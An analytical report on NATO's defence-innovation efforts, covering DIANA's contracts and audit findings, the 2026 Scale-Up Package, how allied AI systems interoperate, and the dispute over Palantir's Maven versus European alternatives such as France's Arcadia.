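At the June 2025 summit in The Hague, the Dutch defence ministry signed a prototyping contract with Lobster Robotics for a drone that maps the seabed. According to NATO DIANA's *DIANA at the NATO Summit* (2025), the company was to deploy the drone "in support of operational needs" and could expand production as a result. This seems the closest of the four to regular use.

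The contract most relevant to AI went to MyLanguage, a Californian company whose software translates speech between 23 languages offline. NATO DIANA (2025) reported that British military medics were trialling it. DIANA says the product removes the need for human interpreters, but it gives no error rates. Mistranslating a dose or an allergy could be worse than not translating it, so the trial ought to measure serious mistakes as well as speed.

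The other two contracts are at an earlier stage. In April 2026 DIANA awarded HonuWorx a contract on Canada's behalf for an engineering study of how its underwater system could work at greater depth (NATO DIANA, 2026). In May Britain's defence ministry gave one to Microamp, a Polish company, for trials of a 5G communications system. NATO DIANA (2026) stressed that the equipment arrived six weeks after the opt-in request. That is fast, but the six weeks don't include the time Microamp spent applying to DIANA and going through its programme, or the trials themselves.

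None of the four announcements reports a production order placed without further competition, or routine use by forces. There may be unpublicised cases, because ministries can buy directly from a DIANA company and do not advertise everything they use. It is too early to judge the 2026 cohort, since ten of its Mission Track companies started only in August. The first cohort, which came from challenges launched in 2023, is a fairer test. In 2025 the allies set themselves a general limit of 24 months for adopting new technology. This was too late to apply to the first cohort, but by that standard some of its products should be in service by now.

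Participants and officials mostly agree that procurement is the bottleneck. Wired-Gov's *A UK Perspective on NATO DIANA's Mission Track Programme* (2026) describes the experience of JET Connectivity, a British company on Mission Track that credits DIANA's funding and mentoring for its progress. It opens by saying that for many young companies the difficulty is "finding a route to adoption", not developing the technology. According to IO+'s *In modern warfare, slow innovation can cost lives*, a panel at an event organised by Dutch and Belgian accelerators in DIANA's network blamed procurement queues, slow validation and integration problems.

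DIANA relies mainly on the Rapid Adoption Service to get companies' products into military use. DIANA's general counsel, Thomas McSorley, told Brainport Eindhoven that a company can now "go from idea to delivery without leaving the ecosystem". The rules allow this, but DIANA would make a much stronger case by publishing one example of a product that had gone from idea to delivery this way, with the date of each step and the number of units in use.

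### What the auditors found

The International Board of Auditors for NATO approved DIANA's 2024 accounts only after DIANA had corrected them. The first version showed about €10 million in loan proceeds that DIANA had not received that year. The board had found serious errors in every set of accounts since 2022. It also found that temporary staff had voted on recruitment panels, which broke DIANA's rules. DIANA replied that it had started with almost no permanent staff and had stopped the practice by 2025.

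The auditors found that DIANA paid companies their grants in advance and did not require them to show how they had spent the money. The rules required proof of payment for testing, but companies gave DIANA only their own invoices and nothing from the test centres. The auditors warned of waste and possible fraud, though they did not report finding any. DIANA agreed to require financial reports. It defended its practice on testing, saying that it accepted a company's invoice only with a satisfactory test report, which showed that the work had taken place.

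There is a reasonable case for light paperwork, because a ten-person start-up may give up on NATO if a €100,000 grant comes with the same accounting rules as a warship programme. Test reports deserve stricter requirements because they may be the best evidence a future buyer has, and a place on DIANA's programme is no substitute for them.

Money alone does not explain the slow progress. In 2024 DIANA spent about €25 million of its €30 million budget and carried most of the rest forward. Some allies were also late in paying, and at the end of 2024 they still owed €5.6 million for 2023. A larger budget would let DIANA support more companies, but it would not require any ministry to buy from them.

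### What the 2026 package changes

The Innovation Scale-Up Package, which allied leaders endorsed in Ankara in July 2026, is meant to address the lack of buyers. In the text NATO published, allies commit to link new challenges to contracting routes identified in advance, "where relevant". This commitment is probably the most useful part of the package for AI companies. It also implies that such routes were often missing before, although DIANA's charter already required strong potential for adoption.

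The package includes NATO's first public list of what it wants from innovators. The five areas are large land formations, air and missile defence, deep strike, medical evacuation and logistics. AI could contribute to all of them, but the list contains no quantities, budgets or purchase dates. NATO encourages allies to add their own funding plans, which would be much more useful to a start-up deciding whether to hire engineers.

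The rest of the package covers finance and production. Allies ask banks, pension funds and other investors to put more money into defence companies over the next three years. A new network called the NATO Engine will connect companies that need manufacturing capacity with factories that have some to spare. NATO's procurement agency is running a pilot, but companies make their own deals. The network could greatly help a drone maker but would do little for a company that sells planning software. The package sets no minimum amount that allies must buy, so its effect depends on whether ministries attach contracts to future challenges.

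In a separate agreement on 29 October 2026, DIANA and Ukraine agreed to open opportunities to develop and test technology together (NATO, 2026). This may give buyers better evidence, because tests that draw on Ukraine's experience could expose weaknesses that a demonstration would miss. However, a product that works against Russian jamming in one region may still need testing elsewhere.

Companies looking for investment can also turn to the NATO Innovation Fund, a venture capital investor that is easy to confuse with DIANA. The fund buys shares in companies and needs some of them to grow in value, while DIANA gives fixed sums and takes no shares or rights over a company's inventions. All 32 allies pay for DIANA, but only some have put money into the fund. A company could use both, with DIANA helping it reach military users and the fund paying for expansion.

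The fund faces the same shortage of buyers, since a defence company without customers is a poor investment. Its chief adoption officer, John Ridge, joined DIANA's chief commercial officer on a panel about the gap between investment and deployment, according to Resilience Media's *Resilience Conference 2025* (2025). NATO (2026) reported that the fund's leaders also met the North Atlantic Council, NATO's main decision-making body, on 4 November 2026 to discuss how to strengthen defence innovation. The Council's members represent the governments that would have to buy the companies' products.

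## Making allied AI systems work together

A ministry that buys an AI product usually gets one that fits its own data and networks. In a NATO operation, another ally's headquarters may also need to use the product's output. Suppose country A runs the hypothetical vehicle detector and sends an alert to country B. B can use the alert only if five things match.

B's software has to read the message's format, which means identifying which part holds the location, which part holds the time, and what units they use. This is the easiest problem because a translation program can usually solve it.

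Both countries also have to interpret the contents of a message the same way. A's tool might label every alert 95% because it finds 95% of vehicles. Only 16% of the alerts in the earlier example were correct, so B's software would be badly wrong if it treated 95% as the chance that a vehicle is really there, and nothing in the message would look faulty.

Access rules and security approval have to match too. One country may allow another to use an image for planning but not for attacks, and the receiving country's system must recognise and enforce that limit. Each country's authorities approve software for their own networks, so a connection may need approval on both sides and may have to be reviewed again when either system is updated.

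Finally, B's commander needs some reason to trust A's output, such as test results from similar conditions. Trust becomes harder to judge when several systems cooperate. If A and B analyse the same satellite image and each reports a vehicle, a third ally may count two independent sightings. To prevent this, each system has to include its source in the report.

### What Link 16 leaves out

Link 16, NATO's standard for sharing battlefield data, shows how much the choice of format can matter. *NATO's digital arsenal*, a paper from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), explains the problem. A radar picks up echoes, called plots. The ship or missile battery operating the radar decides which plots belong to a real object, turns them into a track and shares the track over Link 16. Its system discards weak echoes it cannot identify. Sharing all the raw data would have overwhelmed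 the computers of the 1990s.

An example with invented numbers shows the harm this can do. Suppose one patch of sky in a thousand contains an aircraft, and a radar gets a weak echo from half of the patches with aircraft and 2% of the empty ones. A single weak echo then means only a 2.4% chance of an aircraft, so discarding it is sensible. If a second radar gets a weak echo from the same patch, the chance rises to 38%, and with a third it reaches 94%. If three allies each discarded their own echo, they could all miss an aircraft that they would have found by combining them.

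The calculation assumes that the radars make mistakes independently, but a flock of birds might fool all three. Raw data also reveals how good a sensor is, which some allies may prefer to keep secret. Still, modern software can combine far more data than Link 16 carries, and ECFR credits Delta, Ukraine's command system, with doing so across all of the country's armed forces.

### Why common standards matter

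NATO has 33 parties to connect: the 32 allies and the NATO Enterprise. Linking every pair directly would take up to 528 links (33 × 32 ÷ 2), while connecting each party once to a shared standard would take 33. The gap widens because different services in one country often have different command systems. With three systems per party, there would be up to 4,851 direct links, compared with 99 connections to the standard.

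Members using a shared standard can send only the information it supports, and an alliance that works by consensus is slow to change it. Federated Mission Networking, NATO's framework for connecting national networks in an operation, grew out of problems in Afghanistan. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, chief of AI in the task force that runs Maven for NATO, described the framework's decade of work as "incremental, really hard progress" in AFCEA's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*.

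A company's product can also serve as the hub, and would also need only 33 connections. Needing fewer connections is a reason to use a hub, but it doesn't determine who should control it.

### Three ways to connect the allies

AFCEA's *NATO Prioritizes Data-Centricity for Digital Sovereignty, Interoperability* reports three options that Angel Smith of the data-security company Virtru gave at TechNet International 2026. The allies can all join one nation's system, build a new international one, or keep their own systems and use data-centric security to move data between them. The advantages and drawbacks in the table are a rough assessment, not Smith's.

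| Choice | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One nation's system for all | It already exists, so adoption can be quick | Everyone depends on one country's supplier and laws |
| A new common system | The allies control it jointly | Years of development, and agreement on requirements and funding |
| National systems joined by data-centric security | Each country keeps its own infrastructure | All must agree on labels and identities, and enforce one another's rules |

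Smith and Jason Blais of Mattermost, which sells collaboration software, both argued for data-centric security. Blais said that securing each network separately stops working when an operation spans several domains, such as land, air and cyber. Both companies have a commercial interest in this approach, but it does suit an alliance whose members will not give up their own systems.

Under data-centric security, the owner of a file labels it with access rules, and cryptography binds the label to the file so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. When a person or program requests the file, the system checks the label against the requester's identity and permissions. In Lubecke's example, a country supplies a commercial image marked "not for targeting", and the software keeps it out of the targeting process, which is safer than relying on a tired officer to remember the restriction.

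AI makes the labels harder to manage. A language model might summarize the restricted image and include a vehicle's location. Unless the summary inherits the image's label, that location could still reach the targeting process. But if every output inherits the strictest label among its sources, a summary of a thousand documents may be too restricted for most people who need it. Labels also don't show whether the information is correct, so allies that adopt data-centric security will still need common definitions and shared test results.

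### The goals for 2030

NATO's own plans are mostly based on allies keeping separate systems. Nathan Anderson, the American adviser who called for a wartime footing, said the aim is an alliance-wide cloud by 2030 that gives forces access to data wherever they need it. In this federated cloud, the 33 parties would connect their own clouds instead of moving into one. According to AFCEA, NATO has moved its unclassified work to the cloud and is still moving its restricted and secret work. Anderson said NATO was putting in place standards for identity checks and data-centric security and would test them in operational experiments.

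NATO's 2025 data strategy also aims for a fully integrated Alliance Data Sharing Ecosystem by 2030. NCIA (2026) presented it in Istanbul in May, together with a new framework for using data from exercises to assess interoperability. If NATO published some of those assessments, outsiders could see which systems actually exchange data and how often they fail.

Allied leaders endorsed the general direction at the Ankara summit on 8 July 2026. Their declaration covers it in one sentence: "We are developing an interoperable transatlantic warfighting cloud and adopting powerful AI models" (NATO, 2026). The sentence gives no date, budget or supplier. The word "transatlantic" suggests that Americans and Europeans will share the cloud, but it is unclear whether they will share a standard or an American product.

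### Maven Smart System NATO

Maven is NATO's most advanced attempt to connect its systems with AI. It combines data from separate command systems and from sensors such as satellites and radars. Staff can apply AI models to this data for intelligence, targeting and planning. Maven relies on an ontology, a common description of things such as units and locations, so databases that record the same tank differently can refer to one object.

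NATO bought Palantir's Maven system very quickly. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) dates the purchase to 25 March 2025, six months after NATO outlined the requirement. The allies agreed to buy it without a competition, according to Rozouvan's *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* (2025). NATO did not disclose the price (Breaking Defense, *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension*, 2025).

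There is a good case for buying existing software. An analyst from RUSI, a British think tank, said in the Financial Times' *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir* (2025) that software typically takes years to reach forces and is out of date by then. The drawback is that NATO has no competition results to show that Maven was better or cheaper than its rivals.

Colonel Arnel David, who directs the task force, reported on its progress in his keynote at TechNet International on 9 June 2026. AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026) gives his figures. In less than a year, NATO had integrated 15 systems into Maven. Military users, who build their own applications on the platform, had created just under 50 new ones. His team of eight had obtained approval to run Maven on NATO's secure network in under six months.

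These numbers come from the programme director, and not all of his claims are precise. Three weeks later he wrote of more than 50 applications built during 2025, according to Rozouvan (2026), in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, which is hard to reconcile with fewer than 50 in June 2026. In the keynote he also said that the ten products from DIANA's Decision Superiority challenge were integrated into Maven and came from across Europe, but DIANA had selected them only the day before, and not all of the companies are European.

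The security approval has the best support, because a separate NATO board granted it. NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) adds that NCIA confirmed in June that Maven met all the requirements of NATO's operational command. NCIA had bought the system, so it was partly judging its own purchase.

There is little evidence from users. The general in charge of the Joint Warfare Centre said that Maven automated scripting and the responses of opposing forces in a 2026 exercise. That presumably helped the people running the exercise, but it did not test whether commanders do better with Maven. In March, Vice Admiral James Morley, deputy commander of a NATO headquarters that was about to receive the software, was more cautious. "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us," he said (quoted in Rozouvan, 2026, *NATO's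 JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System*). David has since reported more than 10,000 users, but gave no figures for how often they use it.

Lubecke cites Maven's "combat-proven track record", and AFCEA mentions reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours. That figure comes from the American version and measures speed, not how many targets were correct. Patrick Justel, a French general who was promoting a rival system at the time, says NATO's version has different databases and "certainly not the same performance". No published test seems to give error rates for NATO's version or compare staff working with and without it.

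NATO still uses other command software alongside Maven. In 2024 it signed a contract for SitaWare, a land command system from the European company Systematic, according to Defence Industry Europe's *NATO and Systematic achieve Initial Operating Capability* (2025). The headquarters at Brunssum in the Netherlands has both Maven and SitaWare, so interoperability means connecting several products even within the NATO Enterprise.

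### The dispute over American software

Europeans worried about dependence on the United States long before Maven. In a 2002 debate that AFCEA recalls, Yves Boyer warned that networked warfare would leave only Washington holding the "keys".

ECFR accepts that NATO needs AI-supported command systems, but fears that whoever sets the standards will control how allies fight and upgrade their forces. One of its examples is a nominally open-source American software architecture for drones. The US Air Force manages the updates, and European manufacturers say they cannot see substantial parts of the code. Another is the missiles that Britain and France supplied to Ukraine. Ukraine could not at first use them against targets inside Russia because the mission-planning software and data needed American approval.

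The claim about the drone code is based on interviews with developers at two European manufacturers, which might gain from a European alternative. The missile case is more persuasive because American rules limited weapons that other governments had already supplied.

ECFR wants the code to be open to every participating government, with an independent multinational authority to certify and distribute it. The model is Linux, which many companies adapt while a foundation maintains the core. If Washington refuses, ECFR wants the EU to build its own architecture with Canada, Norway, the UK and Ukraine. It concedes the cost would be high but does not estimate it. A second system would also take skilled engineers from other work, and Europeans would still have to connect it to American forces.

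European code that ran on American models or cloud services would still leave Europe dependent on the United States. ICDS therefore argues that European allies need to be able to use military AI, "especially in the form of advanced models", without the United States.

Defenders of Maven reply that NATO already controls it. David says NATO owns the data, runs the software on its own servers and controls all updates. The question of control became more urgent in October 2026, when Ukraine reported restrictions on a satellite service from the American company SpaceX. Ukrainian and European officials suspected a political motive, though others gave conflicting explanations. Gray (2026) reports in *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system* that Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's business in the UK and Europe, then insisted that neither Palantir nor the US government could switch Maven off.

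If that is right, it addresses the fear of a sudden shutdown, but not of a slow decline. If Washington stopped Palantir from supplying new versions, NATO could keep running the old one, but it would gradually become less secure and less useful. A Palantir employee told AFCEA that the alliance owns all the software, but public statements don't make clear whether NATO has the source code, or the engineers to maintain it alone.

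David also replies that Maven is open to European products. NATO has integrated products from companies in France, Germany, Finland and the UK, and the platform can run models from the French company Mistral. This lets European firms supply NATO and makes individual parts easier to replace. However, their products still plug into Palantir's platform, so ECFR's objection remains.

### Allies are choosing different systems

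Germany and France have not adopted Maven for their own forces. Vice Admiral Daum, the head of Germany's cyber command, called it "inconceivable" to give a company's employees access to the national military database. Mosley answered that customers can run Maven without Palantir staff.

The Netherlands also wants to depend less on Palantir. In June 2026 Derk Boswijk, the state secretary for defence, told parliament that a "fully fledged alternative" must be available within two years (Desmarais, 2026, *Why are European governments reevaluating their agreements*). AFCEA attributed the call to parliament, which had approved a motion in 2025 for more independence from the company. Boswijk said Dutch use of Palantir was very limited, so replacing it should be easier than replacing Maven across NATO's headquarters.

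Poland, by contrast, signed a five-year deal for Maven worth about $300 million on 27 November 2026. The deal drew criticism from experts, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *Experts criticize Poland’s deal with Palantir* (2026). Weeks's *Poland Purchases Palantir’s Maven Software* (2026) reports the Polish defence ministry's statement that Palantir will have no access to the data or encryption keys and no remote access to the system. Those terms address Daum's concern directly, but they do not guarantee future updates.

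France is developing its own system, Arcadia, with Mistral, Safran, Thales and Airbus. Justel called it "our response to Maven" (Ruitenberg, 2026, *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise*). Arcadia spreads data across servers in the field so that command posts can keep working if they lose contact with one another. Justel contrasted this with a distant central cloud, which an enemy could cut off. The design makes sense, but isolated posts would have to work with older data, and the servers would have to reconcile their versions after reconnecting.

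Justel also said that Arcadia follows the Federated Mission Networking standards and that Maven had not integrated them. Palantir replied that Maven complies with the framework's principles and that the company was working with NATO on certification. NATO's military headquarters called Maven compatible. Both sides could be right, because a system can exchange data before anyone certifies it. Certification matters more for allies that don't use Maven, since it would let them connect to it by building to a published standard instead of relying on Palantir.

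France planned to test Arcadia with allies at a NATO interoperability exercise in Poland in June 2026, but no results appear to be public. The system will not enter service before the end of 2027, according to *Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines* (Lausson, 2026). Allies who want a working system before then have a practical reason to choose Maven.

The GLOBSEC US Foundation, a think tank, sees the main danger as "unmanaged decoupling" between NATO and the EU. NATO puts interoperability first while the EU puts sovereignty first, so each could build sensible systems that fail to work together in a crisis. GLOBSEC expects decisions in the next two to three years to determine whether this happens. Poland is buying Maven and France is building Arcadia, so a single system for all allies already looks unlikely. Palantir says it would welcome a connection to Arcadia.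 A useful trial would have Maven and Arcadia exchange the same mission data in both directions, then check whether the labels, meanings and access rules stayed the same.
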